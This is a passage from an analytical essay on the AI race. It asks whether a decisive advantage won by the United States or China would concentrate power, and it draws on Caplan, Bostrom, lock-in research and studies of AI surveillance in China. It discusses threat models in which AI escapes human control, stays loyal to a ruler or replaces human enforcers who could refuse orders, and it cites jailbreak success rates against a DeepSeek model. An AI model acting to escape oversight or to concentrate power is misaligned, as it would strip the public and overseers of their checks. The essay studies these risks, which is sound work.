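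China's shortage of chips makes its intentions harder to judge. A country that lacks the chips to train the largest models has good reason to focus on using smaller ones, whatever it would do with more compute. Open-weight models are also ambiguous evidence, because a developer that is behind may release its models to win users and stop once it catches up. On the evidence so far, several Chinese companies want to build AGI, while the government mainly wants AI used throughout the economy and has not organised a national project to reach superintelligence first.

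American policy is one thing that could change that. If Chinese leaders became convinced that the United States was seeking a decisive advantage, they would have the same reason to race that Americans now give. But a large Chinese project would be hard to hide, for the same reasons Katzke and Futerman give for an American one. It would also need a large share of China's scarce advanced chips, and the companies that now use them would notice. The United States could therefore watch for signs of such a project before deciding to race, though it would lose part of its lead if it noticed them late.

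## Why a decisive advantage could be the worst case for concentrated power

Even if a country gained a decisive advantage, despite its rival's efforts and without losing control of its AI, the case for racing would still need its fourth premise, that this outcome is better than one in which nobody wins. Whether it is better depends largely on who could restrain the winner. Some opponents of racing think that nobody could, and that a decisive advantage could therefore concentrate power more than any event in history, whichever country held it.

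Power is concentrated when one person or a small group can decide matters for everyone else without effective checks. External checks come from rival states. Internal checks come from the people and institutions a ruler depends on or answers to, such as soldiers, officials, courts and voters. The argument has four steps:

1. A decisive advantage removes the external checks, because no rival can resist the winner, shelter its opponents or show its people a better way to live.
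2. Advanced AI removes the internal checks, because a ruler no longer needs people who can refuse.
3. AI can make the result last, by detecting opposition early and by pursuing the ruler's aims after the ruler has died.
4. Power that nobody can check from outside or inside, and that lasts, is as concentrated as power can be.

The fourth step is nearly true by definition. Power is more concentrated when it covers more people, fewer people hold it and it lasts longer, and the first three steps take each of these to its limit. But those steps describe what a decisive advantage would make possible, and a winner might not do all of it.

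### What rival states prevent

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes how other states limit the damage a bad government can do. A state that ruins its economy may lose ground to its competitors or be invaded by them. Some of its people leave. Discoveries made elsewhere eventually reach it, and more successful societies give its reformers something to copy. A bad singleton would rule the whole world and have no outsiders to correct it.

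The economist Bryan Caplan makes a historical case for the same point in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of life and remake their subjects, whereas ordinary dictators mostly want obedience. Caplan asks why the main totalitarian governments ended so soon. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and he thinks Hitler could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, secure even while millions starved. Their systems changed because their successors were less committed. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev began reforms he could not contain.

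In Caplan's account, these successors had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this from its future leaders by isolating itself, but then it stops learning from other countries and falls behind, perhaps so far that one of them can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to compare it with, and no other country could overtake it if it stagnated.

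The evidence for this is thin. Caplan acknowledges that there have been few totalitarian regimes to study and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was in effect a single event. Historians also attribute that collapse to low oil prices, nationalism in the Soviet republics and the cost of keeping up with American weapons. Only the last of these depended on a rival.

A decisive advantage would not remove all the external checks at once either. Armed resistance would immediately become hopeless, but other countries could keep taking in exiles and setting an example until the winner stopped them. If the winner left its neighbours alone, its own people could still compare their country with others, which Caplan thinks undid the Soviet Union. The first step therefore holds fully only if the winner uses its advantage against other countries.

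### The people a ruler needs

In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The plotters included the heads of the army and the KGB, but the commanders of their special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed on its third day.

A ruler can give any order, but other people have to carry it out, and each of them can refuse, stall, leak the order or do the job badly. Suppose an order to fire on a crowd needs ten units to obey, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. In practice, soldiers influence each other, so one refusal can lead to many more. A ruler who is unsure whether the army will obey has a good reason not to give the order.

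Automated enforcement would change this, because AI systems and robots would find, arrest and guard people in place of police and soldiers. If all ten units ran copies of the same model, they would probably all obey or all refuse. The ruler would face one uncertain decision instead of ten, and could test the order on the model beforehand, which is hard to do with an army. Robots cannot yet do most of this work. But to escape this check, a ruler would need to automate only the jobs whose holders could stop the ruler by refusing, not the whole economy.

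Automating the rest of the economy would remove another check on power. Governments need people to work and pay taxes, which is why strikes can bring them down. If machines did nearly all the work, a government could fund itself from data centres, as some now do from oil. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic, though Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive after a government stops depending on its people's work, but Norway's government still needed human soldiers and officials.

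AI could also help citizens restrain their rulers, as Tom Davidson says in the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. He thinks AI could make democracies more responsive and better governed, provided they develop ways to govern AI before it outpaces them. For example, a journalist might use it to go through thousands of public contracts in an afternoon. But exposing corruption only restrains rulers if voters, courts or officials can still act on what they learn.

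### How AI could make power last

Lock-in is an arrangement of power or values that becomes very hard to reverse. In *1984*, which Caplan quotes, George Orwell lists four ways for a ruling group to fall. An outside power can conquer it, badly governed masses can revolt, a strong and discontented middle group can form, or the rulers can lose the will to govern. A decisive advantage would protect a regime from conquest, and automated enforcement would make revolts much easier to suppress. Loss of will is harder to prevent, because the doubters are among the regime's own leaders.

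For this reason Caplan thinks better surveillance of ordinary people would do little to prolong a totalitarian government. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet Union in fear. A regime that wanted to last would need to find the secret sceptics in its own ranks, perhaps with brain scans or genetic tests, or to extend its leader's life so that it rarely faced a succession. Caplan was writing before modern AI, which might help in a simpler way. A ruler could use it to read every official's messages, and eventually to replace many officials.

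"Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how an institution run by AI could avoid the problem of succession. A person's beliefs change with age and cannot be passed on intact, but a computer can copy an AI exactly. The institution could store copies of the original AI, check its working systems against them and replace any that had drifted. If a new situation made its instructions unclear, it could consult a stored copy. The paper concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution, it could pursue the same aims for at least millions of years.

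Having several copies of an AI vote can make errors very rare. If each copy misjudges a case 1 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 per cent. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so voting would not remove a flaw that was there from the beginning. The method preserves whatever aims the AI has, which may not be the aims its owner wanted.

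Lasting tyranny is an unusual danger because it becomes more likely as engineers get better at making AI do what its owners intend. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists successful alignment to bad values as one route to totalitarian rule, along with better surveillance and AI that is openly or secretly loyal to a would-be ruler. It also notes that little empirical work exists on the threat. The case for AI lock-in rests mainly on reasoning about what technology could do, and no government has tried anything close to such lock-in.

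Technology has sometimes worked against dictators. Orwell's critics point out that fax machines and photocopiers helped people in the Soviet bloc learn about the outside world and organise. Bostrom adds that cryptography, which lets people communicate in secret, could make some kinds of central control harder. Caplan replies that past technology is a poor guide to future technology. He has a point, because a photocopier only helps people who are willing to resist, while AI could also help a dictator by replacing people who might refuse to suppress that resistance.

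### When only some checks are missing

Communist Albania had almost no internal checks on power. Enver Hoxha ruled it for four decades, banned religion and broke with one foreign ally after another. But Albania was still exposed to changes in the countries around it. Hoxha died in 1985, and within a few years the other communist governments of eastern Europe had fallen. Thousands of Albanians crowded onto ships to Italy in 1991, and the party lost power in an election the following year.

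North Korea shows that a dictatorship can last a long time even with rivals. Its ruling family has passed down power twice, and its nuclear weapons deter the kind of invasion that Caplan expects a backward regime to face eventually. But it rules only about 26 million people, and tens of thousands have escaped to South Korea, whereas a regime that ruled the world would leave no other country to escape to.

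A state can also lack external checks but still keep its internal ones. The United States had no equal after 1991, but its presidents still left office when their terms ended, and its courts still ruled against them. In 2008, despite the president's opposition, the Supreme Court decided in *Boumediene v. Bush* that foreigners held at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in American courts.

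A country's internal checks protect its citizens better than they protect foreigners, though. Those in the United States did not prevent the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Iraqis could not vote in the US elections that followed. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States and 17 per cent in China, so even a perfectly democratic winner would make decisions for a large majority who could not vote it out.

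The two kinds of check also support each other. A president who defied the courts today would risk losing allies, investors and scientists to other countries, but that risk would shrink if no other country were strong enough to take advantage. Courts and legislatures, in turn, can stop a government from abusing its power abroad. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, warns that AI of this kind could put power over civilisation in the hands of a small ruling class, which might corrupt their values and erode the democracy the race was supposed to protect. An AI able to overcome a nuclear rival could probably also do much of the work of soldiers and officials, so the winner might lose both kinds of check within a few years.

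### Whether some checks would survive

The second step depends on AI obeying. Developers could instead train it to refuse unlawful orders. Automated enforcement might then restrain a ruler better than an army does, because every copy would refuse and none would have a family the ruler could threaten. Under Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, they should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks them to.

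This protection depends on the people who control the training. Whoever holds a model's weights can usually train the refusals out of it, or can order a different model for military use. A ruler who controls the legislature can make the order lawful. And an AI that would defy its government over a coup might defy it by mistake over something else, so officials will want to be able to overrule it. Refusals would be most useful if several independent bodies had to agree before anyone could change them.

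The winner might also have to share its advantage. Frontier AI depends on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, and in the United States private companies build and run the models. These allies and companies could threaten to withhold their help, but chips already in a data centre keep working, so the threat gets weaker as the stockpile grows. If allies could stop the leading country from dominating others, the whole coalition would hold the decisive advantage. Its members would check each other to some extent, but they might not restrain how the coalition treated everyone else.

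The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that a democracy should keep its AI in many hands for competitive reasons too. An authoritarian state already concentrates power and faces no domestic backlash for it, so the United States cannot beat China at centralisation. It can offer plurality, which China could not copy without loosening its control. This probably understates how much centralisation harms dictators. As Caplan notes, people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But the same regime built nuclear weapons very quickly once Stalin made them the overriding priority. If superintelligence mostly takes money, chips and electricity, centralisation may be a good way to get it first, and a government in a hurry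 will be tempted to centralise.

A dominant country might choose to share what it had won. Amadori and colleagues describe Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the technology. A partial precedent is the American proposal in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, to put atomic energy under an international authority. The plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused.

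The Soviet objection would be stronger against a decisive advantage, because nobody could enforce the winner's promise and a later government could withdraw it. Republican political theory (unrelated to the American party) holds that people are unfree if someone could dominate them at will, even if that person is kind. A generous winner would do much less harm than a cruel one, but by this standard power would be just as concentrated.

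Some of OpenAI's founders reasoned in a similar way about their own company. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay by a scholar of constitutional design, quotes a 2017 email from Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever to Elon Musk. All three feared that someone might use AGI to create a dictatorship, so Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should avoid "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", an objection that applied whatever Musk intended.

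Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh look to republican constitutional design to restrain superintelligence. In his 2007 book *Bounding Power*, Deudney argued that people need protection both from anarchy, in which nobody restrains anybody, and from hierarchy, in which nobody restrains the ruler. A republic avoids both by dividing power so that its parts restrain each other. Applied to AI, this might mean that one body controls the data centres, another approves changes to the models and a third has to authorise their use against people.

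Like any constitution, such a design would depend on overseers understanding what they oversee, and a court might not be able to follow a superintelligence's reasons for a recommendation. The design would also have to be in place before anyone had a decisive advantage, because afterwards the holder could refuse it. A government in a race has little time to set it up, and good reason to keep its work secret from the people who would have to debate it.

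### The case for a single dominant power

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually and could be a good thing. It could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship, and it could contain many independent groups with different goals. Its main benefit would be that it could solve global coordination problems, in which states acting in their own interests produce a result that is bad for all of them. Examples include arms races and a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up resources that everyone could have used.

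Bostrom also suggests that a singleton could prevent the worst case described above. If nobody governs the world, some state, group or individual may gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm or rob the rest of humanity. A singleton set up beforehand could stop this and distribute the benefits more fairly. In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom raised the possibility that a democratic world government might protect people from global totalitarianism better than the present system of separate states.

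Caplan answers that any world government would have to start out democratic, and that the danger is that it might later turn totalitarian, when no free country remained outside it. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5 per cent overall. His estimate is 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one, and 0.1 per cent if the number does not fall. He calls these numbers guesswork. The lowest is not very informative, because a world government could hardly emerge without reducing the number of countries. The 25 per cent figure means that even Caplan, who fears world government more than most people do, thinks it would probably not end in lasting tyranny.

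Caplan and Bostrom also disagree about AI. Bostrom thinks a breakthrough in AI could let one nation subjugate the others, creating a singleton without anyone's consent. Caplan finds this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the technology before its owner could reorder world politics. Although he wrote the best-known warning about global totalitarianism, he did not expect a decisive advantage to bring it about. He was writing in 2008, before there was much evidence that AI could speed up its own development, but Chinese labs have so far followed American ones closely enough to support his view.

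Those who prefer several competing powers have to accept a race's risks of war and neglected safety, which Miles Brundage stresses in the Perry World House collection. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups, who could use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons. A single power might stop them more easily than many governments with different rules could. But it would need to monitor people very closely, and it could use the same monitoring against its opponents.

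There are options between one ruler and a free-for-all. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set common standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, since outsiders might lose access to valuable markets. A cartel would still concentrate power in a few hands, but its members could leave or expose each other, and no single member could dictate to the rest. It would solve fewer problems than a world government, and its members would remain rivals who might go to war.

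### Concentrated power and extinction

The worst case for concentrated power may not be the worst outcome of an AI race. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with an "extinction doctrine". Its adherents expect superintelligence to be just as powerful, but think it will escape human control and probably kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless. In either case, no person would hold power. Humanity could avoid extinction and still end up under a permanent dictator, because the methods that keep AI under human control would also let a dictator control it.

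Most people would consider extinction worse than totalitarianism. Caplan notes that three-quarters of Cambodians survived the Khmer Rouge, the totalitarian regime that killed the largest share of its own people, and survivors can rebuild. But he wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The answer depends on whether the regime could ever end and what life under it would be like. A government that controlled people with drugs or flattery might need little violence, and philosophers would disagree about how bad that would be.

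People who fear extinction may be willing to accept more concentrated power to prevent it. Caplan grants that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity really were doomed without decisive action. In a post for the economics site Econlib (2008), he repeats his warning that governments uniting against other global dangers could open the way to a greater one. He estimates a 25 per cent chance that a world government would become a lasting tyranny. If such a tyranny were as bad as extinction, a world government would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to be worth having, leaving aside its other effects. If tyranny were a tenth as bad, 2.5 points would be enough.

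A decisive advantage won in a race would do worse on this test than a world government formed by agreement. Caplan's 25 per cent estimate applies to a government that begins as a democracy, and the risk would presumably be higher for one that began by overpowering its rivals. The race would also raise the risk of extinction before anyone won.

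## A decisive advantage held by China's party-state

The argument about lost checks applies to any country that gains a decisive advantage. Many advocates of racing think it applies most strongly to China, a party-state in which the Communist Party runs the government, the courts and the army. The party's leaders already hold power at home, so they would not have to seize it before using the advantage.

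The claim is easiest to test by asking whether China's party-state is deliberative, meaning that its leaders have to defend their decisions in public against free criticism, and that others can reverse those decisions and replace the leaders. If it is not, a Chinese victory would put everyone's future in the hands of leaders who don't have to answer for their mistakes.

This claim assumes that a few people already hold power in China, and that nobody can freely criticise their decisions or vote them down. It also assumes that these leaders would use the advantage to entrench themselves and extend their control, and that nobody outside China could then correct them. A decisive advantage would, almost by definition, prevent outsiders from correcting them by force. Researchers can check how China makes decisions, but they can only forecast what its leaders would do with such an advantage.

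### The case against a Chinese lead

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the groups he fears might use AI to seize or entrench power, based on how much AI each can use, how much political power it starts with and whether it has a history of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because no other government combines advanced AI, autocratic rule and a high-tech surveillance state to the same degree. He expects the Chinese people to suffer most, since "they have no voice in the actions of their government".

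Amodei describes four tools that such a government might use. Armed drones could defeat foreign armies and follow the country's own citizens. AI that reads every message could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. AI companions that learn about a person over years could shape that person's opinions. An AI strategist could plan how to combine these tools. If one country's military had such AI and nobody else had anything comparable, Amodei thinks the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice, and could end in a global totalitarian dictatorship.

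Anthropic makes a similar case in *2028*. It warns that AI could replace a regime's human enforcers, and says that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for using it everywhere. It reports that the People's Liberation Army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and expects regimes to field new AI capabilities within weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners its Claude Mythos Preview model, which can find flaws in software and link them into an attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built the model first, the party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

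Anthropic adds that Chinese labs are less careful. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about accidents and misuse, but they are weak evidence about the risk of tyranny, and a government that wanted safer models could order its companies to make them.

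The bad outcome that Anthropic's paper describes in detail is much milder than a decisive advantage. In its second scenario for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, but China gains ground through faster adoption, cheap exports and AI-assisted hacking. The paper supports the claim that more capable AI would strengthen the party, but doesn't show how the party would come to dominate everyone else.

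In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner writes that the Communist Party could completely enforce its own version of the truth if it had a robotic army and police force that obeyed a single leader.

He also says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and he would rather trust "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption". This argument applies even if China's leaders mean well, because they would still make mistakes about economics, medicine or how people should live. If nobody could criticise or replace the leaders, many of those mistakes would go unnoticed, and a decisive advantage would extend them to people outside China.

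### Who makes decisions in China

Xi Jinping heads the party, the state and the armed forces. The Politburo Standing Committee, seven men including Xi, makes the most important national decisions. It meets in private and publishes no record of its arguments or votes. Several larger bodies formally rank above it. Every five years, about 2,300 delegates to a party congress elect a Central Committee of some 200 full members, which then elects the Politburo, its Standing Committee and the general secretary. In practice, the top leaders agree on the names beforehand, and the larger bodies approve them.

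Many more people influence the details. The party has about 100 million members, and its officials run every province, ministry and large state company. In their 1988 book *Policy Making in China*, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described how ministries and provinces bargained over energy projects and could hold them up for years. Xi has since moved more decisions into party commissions, including one for science and technology set up in 2023. Officials can still delay a policy or carry it out badly, but they cannot openly campaign against it.

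China's constitution calls the National People's Congress the highest organ of state power. Its nearly 3,000 deputies meet for a week or two each March. Voters directly elect only township and county congresses, and each level then elects the deputies for the level above. The full congress has never voted down a law that the leadership put before it. In 1992 about a third of the deputies opposed the Three Gorges Dam or abstained, an extraordinary protest by Chinese standards, but the project still went ahead.

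The congress has more influence over ordinary legislation. Its standing committee of about 170 members meets throughout the year, revises bills and publishes drafts for comment. In 2005 a Beijing law professor attacked a draft law on private property as a betrayal of socialism, and the congress did not pass it until 2007. Public argument can therefore delay a law, at least when the leadership is divided or unsure.

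Until 2018 China's constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. Mao had ruled until his death, and Deng Xiaoping said in a 1980 speech that lifelong tenure and too much power in one person's hands had done the country great harm. Deng's generation introduced the limit in 1982. In February 2018 state media announced a plan to remove it, and censors on the social network Weibo blocked phrases such as "I don't agree". Two weeks after the announcement, the National People's Congress approved the plan by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions.

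The change had little legal effect, because the posts that matter most, general secretary of the party and chairman of its military commission, never had a fixed term limit. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, pointed this out and denied that the amendment meant tenure for life. But the limit on the presidency had supported an expectation that leaders would hand over all three posts after about ten years, as Hu Jintao did. Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022 and as president in 2023, with no obvious successor. Without that expectation, officials no longer know roughly when the leader will lose power.

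Xi's colleagues could in principle still remove him. Politburo members had Mao's closest allies arrested in 1976, a month after he died, and party elders forced out the general secretary Hu Yaobang in 1987. At present, Xi's colleagues seem to be in more danger of removal than he is. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a Politburo member and one of the two vice-chairmen of the military commission. Removing Xi would require senior officers and officials to act together, a check that automated enforcement would weaken. Politburo members would therefore have their own reason to fear Xi gaining a decisive advantage.

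### Consultation without the power to remove anyone

Ordinary people in China take part in some decisions. *Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren, 2017) explains this by separating deliberation from democracy. Deliberation here means influencing people by giving reasons, without threats, payments or deception. Democracy means giving people some power over the decisions that affect them, such as votes and rights. A ruler can therefore ask for arguments and be persuaded by them but keep the final decision, which the paper calls authoritarian deliberation.

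Most of their examples are local. In 2005 the city of Wenling held a Deliberative Poll, in which a nearly random sample of residents discussed how to spend public money, and the city later made the process permanent. Yanjin County in Yunnan let randomly chosen citizens and elected representatives propose changes to the budget and settle them by majority vote. The city of Haining keeps a pool of 100 jurors, 40 of them ordinary citizens. People with a complaint choose jurors from the pool, and those jurors can vote on whether officials have done an adequate job.

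The subjects of public consultation have also become more serious. When Baogang He suggested citizens' juries for petitions at a Beijing workshop in 2005, officials dismissed the idea as too idealistic. Within about a decade, local governments were holding public debates on land seizures, demolitions and compensation. The number of official documents about public hearings rose from 193 in 2001 to 1,833 in 2010 and stayed above 1,400 a year until 2016. Much of this growth happened before Xi took office, but He and Warren found that consultation continued while Xi tightened political control.

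In its 2021 white paper "China: Democracy That Works", China's State Council describes the country's political system as "whole-process people's democracy". It argues that voters elsewhere matter only at election time, while Chinese citizens take part continuously through consultation, management and oversight. Officials often cite the 2020 civil code, which drew more than a million comments from about 425,000 people. The white paper also says that a democracy should be judged by whether it solves the people's problems.

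Some of this is a fair criticism of countries where voters have little influence between elections. But being able to comment on a civil code is very different from being able to stop it. He Baogang and Warren report that political elites choose which subjects people may discuss, at what level of government and in which forum. China has no effective separation of powers within its governments and almost no independent oversight. In Liao's *A Q&A with He Baogang*, He says that the party fears competitive elections because, unlike deliberation alone, they would undermine one-party rule.

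People in China also have some freedom to criticise the government. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in a 2013 study that Chinese censors left up many posts attacking officials and policies, and concentrated on deleting posts that might bring people together to act. Since then the party has tightened its control, and criticising Xi is especially dangerous. Even the earlier, looser system stopped people from organising, which they would need to do to replace a leader.

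The end of the "zero-Covid" policy shows how China's government can reverse a decision without deliberation. In late November 2022, people in many cities protested against lockdowns, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to step down. The government dropped most restrictions on 7 December. Public anger probably hastened the change, as did the policy's cost and its failure to contain a more infectious variant. But the government never had to defend the timing of the change against critics in public, the police detained some protesters, and Xi kept his job.

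China's system therefore does deliberate on some matters. A resident of Haining may have more say over a compensation dispute than many people in democracies would. But citizens have no forum where they can put the leader's tenure, the use of the army or the control of a superintelligence on the agenda, and they can't bind or remove the leader by vote. The system is non-deliberative, by the definition above, on the decisions that would matter after a decisive advantage.

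### Whether AI helps the party suppress dissent

The most careful evidence that AI strengthens the party's control comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They matched news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts, including 28,023 security contracts with companies that make facial-recognition AI.

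They first compared prefectures, the level of government below a province, to check whether unrest leads local governments to buy the technology. A standard deviation measures how widely values usually spread around their average. One standard deviation more unrest in a quarter was followed by about 0.2 standard deviations more AI purchases by local security agencies in the next quarter.

Something else, such as a local economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the police demand for facial recognition. The economists therefore repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from the weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Thunder and rain affect whether people go out to protest but should not otherwise make police want facial recognition. The effect was larger in this test, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

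Whether the AI works is harder to measure, because police buy it where they expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues compared how much weather that favours unrest increased it in places where police had bought different amounts of AI. With an average stock of AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation larger, the same increase raised unrest by about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras roughly halved the weather's effect, while cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest.

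AI in public hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that the reduction wasn't just a result of richer or better-run places having both more AI and less unrest. The size of the reduction is uncertain. The estimate is a quarter, but the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about a half.

*AI-tocracy* also supports the idea that AI can replace human enforcers. Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Repression helped the AI companies too. Within two years of its first security contract from a prefecture with above-median recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of these products were for commercial customers. Companies with these contracts also became three times as likely to start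 exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the regime and its AI industry can strengthen each other.

"AI-tocracy" does not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation. Its data end in 2020 and cover facial recognition, which mostly identifies people. Today's language models can read what people write, so they could be much more useful to a censor. But reducing unrest by a quarter when the weather favours protest is far from making a government impossible to overthrow.

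Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, where the authorities combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to repress Uyghurs and other minorities. Anthropic argues that humans alone could not have carried out repression on this scale. But the campaign also needed many people. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertisements for security jobs in the region in the year from August 2016. At that stage the police used the technology to identify people to visit or detain, but officers still had to make the visits and arrests. Xinjiang is therefore strong evidence that the party will use AI for repression, but much weaker evidence that it can already do so without people.

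The party has extended its censorship to AI models. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's refused about a third of them, while the American models refused fewer than 3 per cent. If people came to rely on AI for most of what they know, whoever trained the dominant models could hide a subject from them without deleting any posts about it.

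In a second 2023 paper, "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI", Beraja and his co-authors found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. Their purchases of American AI showed no such pattern. The purchases from China coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. A government that was already becoming more repressive might buy the technology for that reason, so the study does not show that Chinese exports caused the decline. Anthropic's statement that the exports have entrenched authoritarianism abroad is plausible but goes somewhat further than this evidence.

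### From repression at home to power abroad

None of this proves that Chinese leaders want to rule the world, because a government can be brutal to its own people and have limited aims abroad. Amodei writes that even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people permanently. He thinks this may be the default outcome in China. If so, tyranny in China does not require a decisive advantage, and an American lead would not be enough to prevent it. Amodei hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could limit such abuses, but that would mean interfering in how another nuclear power governs itself.

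Chinese leaders say they don't want to dominate anyone. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation. According to the introduction to Di's *China's AI Strategy*, a translated essay by a Chinese scholar, the leadership so far seems to prefer practical uses of AI to the pursuit of superintelligence. If so, Beijing may have no plan for a decisive advantage because it doesn't expect to gain one.

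Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations in 1974 that if China ever became a superpower and bullied other countries, the people of the world should oppose it and help the Chinese people overthrow it. A decisive advantage would make that impossible. Official statements of restraint are also weak evidence of how a government would behave without rivals, because a government that still has rivals gains by reassuring them.

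China's conduct is better evidence, although it is mixed. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea, and Beijing called the ruling void and kept its bases there. It refuses to rule out using force to take Taiwan. Under the security law it imposed on Hong Kong in 2020, Beijing claims jurisdiction over offences that foreigners commit abroad, and in 2023 the Hong Kong police offered HK$1 million each for information leading to the capture of eight activists living overseas. Yet these disputes mostly concern territory that Beijing regards as its own or people who challenge the party's rule, and China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

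A forecast that the party would pursue limited aims is therefore easier to defend than one that it would try to govern the world. With a decisive advantage, the leadership would probably take Taiwan, silence its critics abroad and stop any other country from becoming strong enough to threaten it. It might leave most governments to run their own schools and hospitals. But even these limited aims could remove the external checks on the party, because people everywhere would lose the ability to organise against it. Aschenbrenner, who fears much worse, admits that he does not know the party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone.

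Much of the case is still assertion. The post *China won't win the AI race* on the forum LessWrong calls the claim that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage "tremendously underexamined". *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that dominance in AI would not necessarily bring such an advantage. Its author supports the United States in the race but wonders whether that preference comes partly from having more American friends. There is strong evidence that the party represses people at home and uses AI to do it, but no comparable evidence about what it would do with power that no modern state has had.

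### Whether the system could change

China's political system has changed a great deal before. After Mao's death, the party turned towards the market, and in 1981 it formally condemned his Cultural Revolution, a violent campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society. The term limits followed soon after, and a successor to Xi, who was born in 1953, might restore them. A Chinese victory might therefore give the advantage to a harsh government that later becomes more open.

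He and Warren describe one way consultation could lead to democracy over time. People who have had a say in local budgets may come to expect a say elsewhere, and officials who cannot get agreement may find it easier to hold a vote. He and Warren know of no country that has democratised this way, and they expect consultation to strengthen the party in the short term.

A decisive advantage would make this path harder, because it would weaken the party's reasons for consulting anyone. According to He and Warren, officials consult people partly to learn what they want, to calm those who might protest and to win the cooperation of businesses whose taxes they need. Officials could also suppress protest, but each further use of force brings less benefit and may damage the economy. AI surveillance could tell officials what people want without asking them, automated policing would reduce the resources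 needed to use force, and an economy run by machines would need less cooperation. The party might still consult people out of habit or principle, but it would no longer lose much by stopping.

A new leader might not bring change either, if his predecessor had already replaced many officials with AI trained to follow the predecessor's aims. Whether a leader could do this would depend partly on whether the rest of the Politburo noticed the danger while he still needed them.

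## A decisive advantage held by the United States

Americans can criticise their leaders, sue them and vote them out, so an American victory would begin with much stronger checks on power than a Chinese one. But these rights restrain leaders only while those leaders depend on people who respect the rights. If the AI that let the United States dominate China also let a few Americans do without soldiers, officials and employees, American democracy could end even though the country had won the race.

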